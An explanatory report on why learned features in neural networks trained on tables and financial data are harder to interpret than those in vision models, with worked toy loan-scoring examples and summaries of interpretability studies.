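# Why learned features in tabular and financial models are hard to interpret, and what is used instead

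## What are a feature detector, a tabular model and a financial model?

A neural network learns from examples, and during training it builds up internal quantities that nobody specified in advance. Interpretability research tries to work out what those quantities stand for. This has gone fairly well for networks that classify photographs, and researchers have given many of their individual parts names such as "curve detector" and "dog-head detector". They have mostly been unable to do the same for networks trained on market prices or on tables, such as a bank's loan applications or a hospital's patient records.

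There are at least three possible reasons why learned features in tabular and financial networks are hard to interpret, and people often confuse them. The networks may never form readable features. They may form definite features that no human language has a word for. Or the evidence that a given feature exists may be faulty. Lenders and analysts still have to explain predictions, so they use methods that don't require interpreting learned features. They can divide a prediction among the input columns, fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one, or use a model simple enough to read from the start.

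### A loan-scoring network small enough to work by hand

A lender has a table of past borrowers, with one row per person. Three columns describe each borrower: credit utilisation (the share of the available credit limit in use), missed payments, and the age of the account. A fourth column, the label, records whether the borrower defaulted (failed to repay). To put the three inputs on a common scale, the lender converts each value to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its column's mean, so 0 is average and 2 is unusually high. The converted columns are u, m and a, respectively.

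Here is an invented network for this table, far smaller than anything a lender would use:

h1 = max(0, u + m − a)

h2 = max(0, u − m)

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2

h1 and h2 are neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, which here changes any negative result to zero. The number a neuron outputs for a given applicant is its activation. Together, the two neurons form a hidden layer, called "hidden" because its values appear in neither the table nor the prediction. Real networks stack several such layers, often with hundreds of neurons in each.

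Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A value of 0 means an even chance, and lower values mean a safer borrower. For an average applicant, (0, 0, 0), both neurons output zero and the score is −2, which means about a 12% chance of default. The applicant (2, 1, −1) has high utilisation, somewhat more missed payments than usual and a fairly new account. Here h1 = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and h2 = 2 − 1 = 1, so the score is −2 + 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, which means about a 62% chance of default.

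Nothing in this network is secret. The formula for h2 is complete, and still it supplies no word for what h2 measures.

### Features, detectors and superposition

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about a photograph classifier called InceptionV1. Its glossary defines a feature broadly, as any function that turns the input into a single number, and reserves "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property people can articulate. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to represent internally. A feature detector is the neuron or direction that tracks that property. A direction is a fixed weighted mix of neurons. In the loan network, the output depends on the direction 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2. A concept is a category people already have a word for, such as a curve or an overstretched borrower. Naming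 a feature means matching it with a concept.

These are working definitions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with authors from most of the groups active in the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Any count of features therefore warrants some caution.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated features, and Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite this neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts with no common element, which suggests that it isn't responding to some subtle visual property that all three share.

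"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" explains neurons that respond to unrelated things by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell which is present, and the network needs fewer neurons.

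Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reduce the idea to an example with two features and one number to store them in. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores only the difference between them. A positive value means that one feature is present, and a negative value means the other is. When both are present, they cancel to zero, as if neither were present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and a reader of the stored number can recover a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That share is about 0.95 at p = 5% and zero at p = 50%, so the scheme depends on features being rare. It also depends on reading the number with a bend like the one in h1 and h2, since a purely linear reading recovers only half the variance however rare the features are.

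Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though people sometimes treat it as proof. In a layer of two neurons, two features can lie along perpendicular directions that both run diagonally between the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features do not overlap, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis.

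### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could record h1 and h2 for ten thousand applicants and train a probe to predict whether each is self-employed. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that the network may not use it. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since a linear probe scores badly in the two-feature example above even though the features are there.

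Ablation means switching off part of a network, typically by setting its activations to zero, and measuring what changes. Activation patching instead copies an activation from one run of the network into another, to find which parts account for the difference between the runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024), a paper from the financial company Discover, illustrates patching with two sentences about Mary and John at a store. The sentences differ only in who hands over the drink, so a different name correctly completes each one, and patching shows which parts of a language model affect the choice of name.

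Both tools work on the loan network with pencil and paper:

| Run | h1 | h2 | Log-odds | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Applicant (2, 1, −1) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Applicant (2, 1, −1), h2 ablated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Average applicant, h1 patched in from (2, 1, −1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Average applicant, h2 patched in from (2, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 18% |

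Most of the gap between these two applicants runs through h1. The table is silent on what h1 means.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reproduce a layer's activations through its own, much wider hidden layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers use these networks because single neurons in language models very rarely track one concept, so they have to look for features in patterns across many neurons. They hope that each unit of the wide layer will pick out one such pattern. Good scores are not enough to show that it does. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

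The tools therefore support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale and ask for an intervention with a measured change in behaviour for claims near the top. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly counts a feature as scientifically useful only when its interpretation has been causally validated.

### Models for tables

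Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns. Each row is one case, and each column is one attribute, either numerical (such as income) or categorical (such as type of employment). Machine-learning papers usually call the columns "features", as *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. Because "feature" has a different meaning in this report, given above, this report calls them columns, except in the standard term "feature attribution", which means dividing a prediction among the input columns.

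The oldest models in use are linear, which means they multiply each column by a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression, the version for yes-or-no outcomes, treats the sum as log-odds. An extra standard deviation of utilisation shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every applicant, so a column's weight fully describes its effect in the model.

Boosted trees are more flexible. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits ("is utilisation above 1.2?", then "are missed payments above 0.5?"), and each route through it ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones, and sums their outputs. Boosted trees were long the default choice for tabular data, and the best-known implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

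A boosted-tree model has no neurons, hidden layers or activations, so the search for feature detectors does not directly apply to it. It consists of splits and end values. Each split tests a named column against a threshold, so any single split is easy to read. But there may be thousands of splits, and a prediction is the sum over all the trees. Boosted-tree models are hard to interpret because of the number of splits and how they interact, whereas in a neural network even a single neuron can be obscure.

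Jiang and colleagues describe a neural network for tables as a linear model with a learned stage in front of it. The learned stage transforms the columns into a new set of numbers, and the linear model takes a weighted sum of them. The loan network has this form, with h1 and h2 as the new numbers. For years, neural networks generally performed worse than tree-based methods on ordinary tables, but better designs have since closed much of the gap.

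With all three families, someone picks a type of model, fits it to one table, tunes it and tests it on held-out rows. A tabular foundation model skips the fitting step. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes how the network takes the new table's labelled rows as input, alongside the row to predict, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. The computation moves to prediction, when the network has to process the whole table, and *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that it grows with the square of the number of labelled rows.

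The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. It relies on attention, an operation that combines information from many items and gives more weight to those that match best. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) examines TabPFN v2, which alternates between attention across rows and attention across columns. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, 2026) instead processes each column separately to capture how its values are distributed, compresses each row into a single list of numbers, and then compares the new row with the labelled ones. For a yes-or-no question, the output is close to a weighted vote. For example, if past defaulters receive 30% of the attention, the predicted chance of default is about 30%.

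Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 only on synthetic tables, which a program generates in very large numbers. The training data included no real loan books, so whatever the model's neurons represent has to apply to any table.

Tabular foundation models now lead the standard rankings. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, every method in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or a heavily optimised system that builds and combines models automatically. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its September release, describes a model with about 220 million adjustable weights that handles up to a million rows, compared with a thousand for the original TabPFN.

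### What financial models predict

In this report, a financial model is any model that makes one of a few kinds of prediction about money. The most common kind is credit scoring, which estimates the probability that a borrower will default. Lenders often pair it with an estimate of loss given default, the share of the loan they would fail to recover. The inputs are a table much like the one above, with more columns. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares models on default prediction. TabPFN-3 scored 0.764 in its default settings, and CatBoost, the strongest conventional learner, scored 0.750 after tuning (higher is better). Foundation models took the top four places, though by these scores a lender that stayed with boosted trees would lose little predictive performance.

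Fraud detection classifies transactions or claims as honest or fraudulent. Honest ones vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so a model that labels everything honest can be right nearly all the time yet catch no fraud. Jiang and colleagues list this kind of imbalance among the persistent difficulties of tabular data, because it biases models towards the majority class.

Return forecasting predicts how much the price of a share or other asset will change over a coming period, counting any income it pays. The data form a time series, but analysts often arrange them as a table, with one row per company per month and columns such as past returns and company size. The order of the months still matters, because if analysts split the rows at random into training and test data, the model can use information from later months to predict earlier ones. This is an example of leakage, in which a model gets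 information about the answer that it would not have when making a real prediction.

A fair test of a model uses later dates than those in its training data, and the foundation models' lead has been weakest on such tests. On BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes them, Prior Labs found that tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on the datasets ordered in time. Size explains part of this gap, because those datasets also tend to be large, and TabPFN-3.5 matched the combinations on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

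## Why can people read many features in vision models?

The neurons in a photograph classifier have far longer formulas than h2 in the loan network, yet researchers have named many of these neurons. They mostly did so by looking at pictures that give a neuron a high activation, rather than by studying its formula.

The early work was on convolutional networks such as InceptionV1. In these networks, a neuron takes its input from one patch of the image, and the network repeats that neuron, with the same weights, at every position. The full set of copies is a channel, and its output shows where in the image the activation is high. A name such as "curve detector" normally refers to a channel, though researchers often call the channel a "neuron" or "unit".

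### Pictures that make a neuron fire

Feature visualisation creates a picture from scratch that excites a chosen neuron as much as possible. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who proposed in 2009 to look for the input x* that solves

x* = argmax h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values. Fixing that size at ρ prevents the search from increasing every pixel without limit. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. To visualise a whole channel, the program maximises the sum of the activations over all positions.

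A limit on size is far too weak a constraint. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that a nearly unconstrained search ends in noise and fine repeating patterns, which excite the network strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but this also weakens genuine edges. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study.

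For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes in scale. They also took the steps in transformed coordinates that remove the usual correlations between nearby pixels and between colours, which further reduced the noise.

A simpler method is to run many photographs through the network and pick out those that activate a channel most, which are called dataset examples. Their weakness is that objects often appear together in photographs. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out that if the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, it is unclear whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. Feature visualisation separates the two because its search adds only what raises the activation.

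Optimizing an image to activate a neuron usually produces a single extreme picture, which can mislead. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, optimizing them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and the pictures mostly shared the texture of fur. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

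### The curve detectors

The most thorough evidence for a named feature is for a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations. Feature visualisation reliably produces curves for these neurons, and the photographs that activate them most contain curves at the expected angle.

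Olah and colleagues also used controlled stimuli, a standard method in the neuroscience of vision. They drew artificial curves and varied their orientation, curvature and background. Each curve detector fired only near its expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the next in the family began to fire.

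One member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched well with how strongly one of the curve detectors fired. The match was less clear for weak activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of that neuron's expected activation, and the rest came from images in which the labeller had seen no matching curve. Some of those images contained faint curves that are easy to miss.

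All of this evidence is about behaviour, and a neuron could act like a curve detector on every image tried but do something else on others. So the team also examined the weights. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along an arc so that the simpler detector at each point matches the curve's direction there. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights.

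The team then replaced the learned weights with handwritten ones. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, according to Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the handmade curve detectors with the learned ones on artificial curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This is much better evidence that the team understood the algorithm than a suggestive picture would be, since someone who had misread it would be unlikely to write a working copy. The copy is still approximate, and the original contains many small weights that nobody has explained. The team expected the work on the curve family to take a week, but it took months.

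### Matching neurons with labels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this kind of inspection with a four-step method for automatically scoring every channel.

1. Collect images in which people have already labelled the contents. The authors merged several datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. One on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
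2. Run every image through the network, record the channel's activation at every position, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold. This marked area is the channel's mask.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled area by the number in either, counting across the whole dataset. The channel takes the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

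Suppose a channel's mask covers 10,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 30,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The score is 4,000 / (10,000 + 30,000 − 4,000), or about 0.11, which is high enough for the channel to count as a dog detector.

The 0.04 threshold looks very lenient, because two areas of equal size reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. The example units that Bau and colleagues display on the project's website score between about 0.09 and 0.29, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method for such low overlaps. However, the scores are low partly because a mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels. Even a mask that lay entirely inside a concept covering 5% of the pixels would score about 0.1. A mask placed at random would score about 0.003 against a concept covering 1%.

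Human raters agreed on an interpretation for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet. For those units, they judged 71% of Network Dissection's labels to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, went on to test whether the named units matter. They studied VGG-16, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and used a slightly different threshold and a second model to label the images. Among the 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responds to aeroplanes, although the training data had labels only for scenes, such as "runway". Its overlap score was only 0.09, but a cut-off on its activation separated aeroplanes from other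 objects in a different photograph collection with 85.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Ablating these four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Ablating the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. This shows that a few units carry most of the information for a given scene. It's weaker evidence that each unit helps by detecting the concept it's named after, because ablation also removes the unit's responses to anything else.

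### What happens when the channels are mixed

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether almost any direction in a layer would look meaningful to someone looking for meaning, using an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer, so that every new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the original network calculates g(f(x)). The altered layer outputs Qf(x), where Q is the rotation, and the altered network then undoes the rotation before applying g, so its predictions are identical to the original's for every image.

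The rotation reduced the number of different concepts that matched at least one channel by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Training had evidently aligned many nameable features with individual channels, which a random choice of axes would not do. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report a similar but weaker impression that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

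The experiment also shows that a network can predict exactly as well with few nameable channels as with many, so good predictions are not evidence that its neurons are nameable. The rotated layer still contains everything the original did, but along directions that someone would have to find, so a network with few nameable neurons may still contain features.

### What the names left out

Even in the best-studied networks, researchers did not understand a large share of the neurons. According to Olah's 2020 slides, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well". Coverage was about 80% in the early layers, so most of the neurons they did not understand were in the later ones.

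Network Dissection also leaves many channels unnamed. *Learned Features* reports that in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 193 of 512 channels matched no concept. Of the 319 matched channels, 91 were dog channels, so a name often fails to distinguish one channel from another. The 193 might respond to nothing in particular, to something people have no word for, or to something ordinary that nobody had labelled, and the score can't separate these cases. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit for a concept missing from Broden would score badly.

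A more awkward problem is that a name may fit only a small part of what a neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) ablated every channel of ResNet-50, one at a time, and measured the effect on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The 15 photographs with the highest activations, the only ones that one automatic naming method uses, accounted for about 0.26% of a channel's total effect on average. The top 0.2% accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% for 31%. The most strongly activating images have a disproportionate effect, but most of the total comes from images that these naming methods ignore. One channel responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow detector.

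### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Those results come from older networks. Many leading image models are now vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine them using attention. Researchers often study the sparse-autoencoder features of these models instead of single neurons. Researchers have also begun to test more carefully whether people understand the features they are shown.

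In one common test, participants see what excites a neuron and then choose which of two new images excites it more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version with 174 participants, some of whom saw no visualisation. Both the type of visualisation and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces a newer visualisation method, includes a similar study in which people predict how covering part of an image will change a neuron's activity.

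A comparison group like the one in *Sparks of Explainability* matters because people can pass such tests without understanding the neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that showed people images that excite a neuron strongly and images that excite it weakly. They replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the neuron did not respond to. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 had seemed easier to interpret, with a score of 83% against 80% for the vision transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the vision transformer scores higher.

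Colin and colleagues therefore designed tests with no answer options to eliminate. Participants saw a generated picture, nine photographs and maps of where a sparse-autoencoder feature fired. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. Two of the models were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained more broadly for use in many tasks.

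| Model | Training | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | foundation model | 71 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 |

People could locate the features of every model far better than chance, so newer vision models have readable features too. But all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled photographs. People were also poor judges of their own understanding, and felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last in both columns. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may rely partly on "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Their study doesn't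 test that idea directly. It also covers only features that were important to a prediction and fired on no more than 10% of image patches, so it gives little evidence about the rest.

Researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders reliably find readable features in vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in an image encoder, an image generator and a model that combines images with text. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more sceptical. They had a captioning model describe 16 squares of each image. A language model then guessed a feature's meaning from the captions and activations for five images, and used the guess to predict activations on ten others. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations,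 with 1 being perfect.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the average correlation ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Captions lose visual detail, so the test itself may account for some of the low correlation. More worryingly, this measure did not agree with an existing measure of whether a feature has a single meaning, and neither correlated strongly with the usual technical scores. A check against human participants found a correlation of 0.62, but it used only 14 images and had a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) identifies a related problem, the shortage of realistic images with known concepts for checking the features.

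*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift at the AI company Anthropic from fully decomposing networks into interpretable parts to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### What made naming possible

People can see the input to a vision model. Feature visualisation returns a picture, and a person can often recognise what is in it even when they had no such category in mind. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. After looking at enough examples, they realised that this pattern helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background, and they called the neurons high-low frequency detectors. The same search would run on a table, but it would return a combination of column values instead of a picture.

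Images also have local structure. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, and a curve is still a curve after a shift of 16 pixels. The constraints that keep feature visualisations natural depend on these facts, and Network Dissection can compare a feature with a label only if the feature fires in a particular place. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people best understood the models whose features fired in smaller, more concentrated areas. The rank correlation between this concentration and the clicking score was 0.91, though with only six models.

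Finally, features were easier to name because people had already labelled many visual concepts. Naming worked less well where few concepts had been labelled. In AlexNet's first layer, which responds to simple colours and textures, raters accepted only 37% of Network Dissection's labels for the units they could interpret, compared with 82% of the labels people had written. The variety of the training images may also have helped, since some networks trained on Atari games seem largely to lack meaningful features, according to Olah's slides.

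## What makes a feature learned from a table hard to name?

For a network trained on a table, searching for the input that most excites a neuron returns a row of numbers. *Learned Features* gives the example of a network predicting credit default from the number of previous loans, the number of mobile phone contracts, the address and dozens of other columns. A neuron's learned feature would be some combination of these columns, and a person would still have to name it.

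A feature learned from a table is hard to name for several reasons. For most of them, there is more evidence that they are true of tables than that they make neurons hard to interpret, because researchers have usually measured accuracy rather than readability.

### A row of numbers instead of a picture

In the loan network, h2 = max(0, u − m), where u is credit utilisation and m is missed payments, both in standard deviations from the mean. The input of length 1 that maximises h2 is (0.71, −0.71, 0), with an activation of 1.41. This input describes someone with fairly high utilisation, few missed payments and an account of average age.

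Suppose borrowers in the table missed 0.3 payments on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In ordinary units, the ideal applicant for h2 would then have missed 0.3 − 0.71 × 0.9 = −0.34 payments, which is impossible.

The constraints that keep image searches realistic don't work for tables. Someone has to write rules for each new table, such as that counts can't be negative, an applicant belongs to only one employment category at a time, and an account can't be older than its holder.

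In the loan network, a single rule that missed payments can't fall below zero changes the answer to (0.94, −0.33, 0), with an activation of 1.28. This applicant could exist, and uses a lot of credit but has never missed a payment. "Heavy user who pays on time" looks like a good name for h2. It fits the following applicants much less well:

| Missed payments | m | u | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
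| 1 | 0.78 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 2.89 | 1 |

All three have the same activation, though the last has missed two payments. h2 measures how far utilisation exceeds missed payments, with each in standard deviations, and lenders have no word for that. With three columns, a reader can see this from the formula. With dozens, it would be much harder to notice that a name based on the best row was wrong.

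Researchers can avoid impossible rows by listing the real applicants that activate the neuron most strongly. They then have to work out which of the values those applicants share activate the neuron and which are coincidental. This is much harder with nine rows of forty numbers than with nine photographs, where a person can often spot the common object at once.

A feature can still be named without a picture. *Learned Features* also describes networks that predict text one character at a time. One neuron was highly active from an opening bracket until the matching closing bracket, while others fired at the ends of lines or inside web addresses. Researchers found these neurons by studying activations on the training text, without any optimised input. People already had the concept "inside brackets" and could check it against the text. A feature learned from rows of numbers is therefore harder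 to name when nobody has a candidate concept in mind. This inference rests on examples, not on a measured comparison of tables with images.

### Columns without neighbours

An image classifier reuses one small detector at every position, so researchers can move a curve around and check that the response moves with it. Table columns have no natural order, which *TabICL* (2025), a paper about a tabular foundation model, calls a defining characteristic of tabular data. A lender could put account age before utilisation without changing any facts about borrowers. But shifting the values one column to the right under the same headings would turn a number of missed payments into an account age. Tables therefore have no counterpart to the shifted or rotated curve, and researchers can't test a neuron such as h2 by moving the same pattern to other columns.

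Ideally, a network's predictions wouldn't depend on the order of the columns. TabICL's basic design has this property, but it sometimes gives different rows nearly the same internal representation. To reduce this problem, TabICL marks each column's position by rotating the numbers that represent the column through an angle that depends on that position. This makes the predictions depend on column order, so TabICL averages them over several orders to reduce the effect.

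*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 49 datasets to measure the effect of removing these position marks. Without them, the first version of TabICL made the same predictions whatever the column order, but lost 15.4 percentage points of accuracy. The second version lost only 0.2 points, but its predictions stayed the same only under circular shifts, in which every column moves along and the last one goes to the front. A trained network can therefore rely heavily on an arbitrary column order, though some models avoid this. Mitra, also in the study, treats all columns alike by design and still has competitive accuracy.

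If a network uses position marks, some of its neurons may respond partly to a column's position. A name that fits such a neuron under one column order might then be wrong under another. This is an inference, since these experiments measured accuracy. Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, but it is uncertain how this affects the readability of learned features.

### Mixed units and correlated columns

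The loan table combines a share, a count and a length of time, whereas every pixel value in a photograph measures brightness. Standardising the columns puts them on a common scale, but it doesn't make subtracting one from another meaningful. In h2, one missed payment cancels 1.11 standard deviations of utilisation, because the standard deviation of missed payments is 0.9. If that standard deviation were 1.8 among another lender's borrowers, one missed payment would cancel only 0.56 standard deviations of utilisation under the same formula.

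Correlated columns cause a further difficulty. Suppose the table also records the applicant's own age, g, and that it has a correlation of 0.95 with account age, a. The neuron h1 computes u + m − a. Here are two substitutes:

u + m − g

u + m − 2a + g

Each substitute differs from the original sum by a − g or g − a. That difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32, so either substitute would give similar predictions. But the original neuron responds to new accounts, the first substitute responds to young applicants, and in the second a higher applicant age raises the predicted risk. Small chance differences in the training sample could determine which of them a network learns.

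*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) trains several models together so that they predict equally well on the training distribution but respond differently to changes in the input. This supports the claim that very different models can fit the same data. It is weaker evidence about hidden neurons, which the method was not designed to compare.

Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated too. Swapping account age for the applicant's age completely changes what a feature should be called, while swapping one pixel for its neighbour rarely changes the name of what is in a photograph.

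Pendyala and Choi (2022) came closest to a controlled test in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*. They chose yes-or-no conditions on a row, such as "age below 25", and looked for matching directions in TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. To find a direction, they ran rows that met the condition and rows that didn't through the network, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called a concept activation vector.

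The method needs example rows. A person can draw examples of a visual concept such as stripes, but making up a realistic row for someone under 25 is much harder, because age is related to education, occupation and other columns. Pendyala and Choi therefore compared four sources of rows for a table of people's demographic details, jobs and incomes. They took rows from the training data, from the test data and from a generative model that had learned how the columns are related. For the fourth source, they sampled each column's value separately and uniformly from its range.

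Rows with separately drawn values didn't give reliable directions, and the classifier's accuracy varied widely. When the researchers repeated the experiment on an artificial table with independent columns, such rows worked almost as well as ordinary ones. Relations between columns therefore probably caused the failure on the income table. The experiment covered only one real table and one type of network, and it tested whether researchers could locate a condition they already had in mind, which is easier than naming an unknown neuron.

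### Rotation invariance

Columns are where most of the meaning in a table lies, yet an ordinary neural network has no built-in tendency to keep them separate. To see why, replace utilisation and missed payments in the loan table with two mixtures:

p = (u − m)/√2

q = (u + m)/√2

This turns the two axes by 45 degrees. It loses no information, because u = (p + q)/√2 and m = (q − p)/√2. But a loan officer would not recognise the quantities p and q.

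A plain network can learn equally well from either version of the table. Each neuron in its first layer takes a weighted sum of the columns, and if the weights rotate along with the columns, the sum stays the same. Training usually starts from random weights that favour no direction, so on average it gives the same results for both tables. A learning procedure is rotationally invariant if its predictions don't change when the training and test data are rotated in the same way.

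Decision trees don't have this property. In the original table, a tree can test whether utilisation is above 1.2 with a single split. In the rotated table, the same test is whether p + q is above 1.70, and a tree that can test only one column at a time has to approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, measured how much the original axes matter. They compared tree-based models with neural networks on up to 10,000 training rows per table, using about 400 combinations of settings for each model on each table. For the rotation experiment, they reshaped each column of numerical classification tables to follow a bell curve, then rotated the columns at random.

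After rotation, the plain network, a tabular design called Resnet, kept its accuracy. The tree-based models lost accuracy, and so did FT Transformer, a network that first processes each column separately. The losses were large enough to reverse the ranking, which on the original tables had been trees first, FT Transformer second and Resnet last. The original columns therefore contain information that a plain network fails to exploit. That finding still holds, although tabular foundation models have since overtaken trees on the standard rankings.

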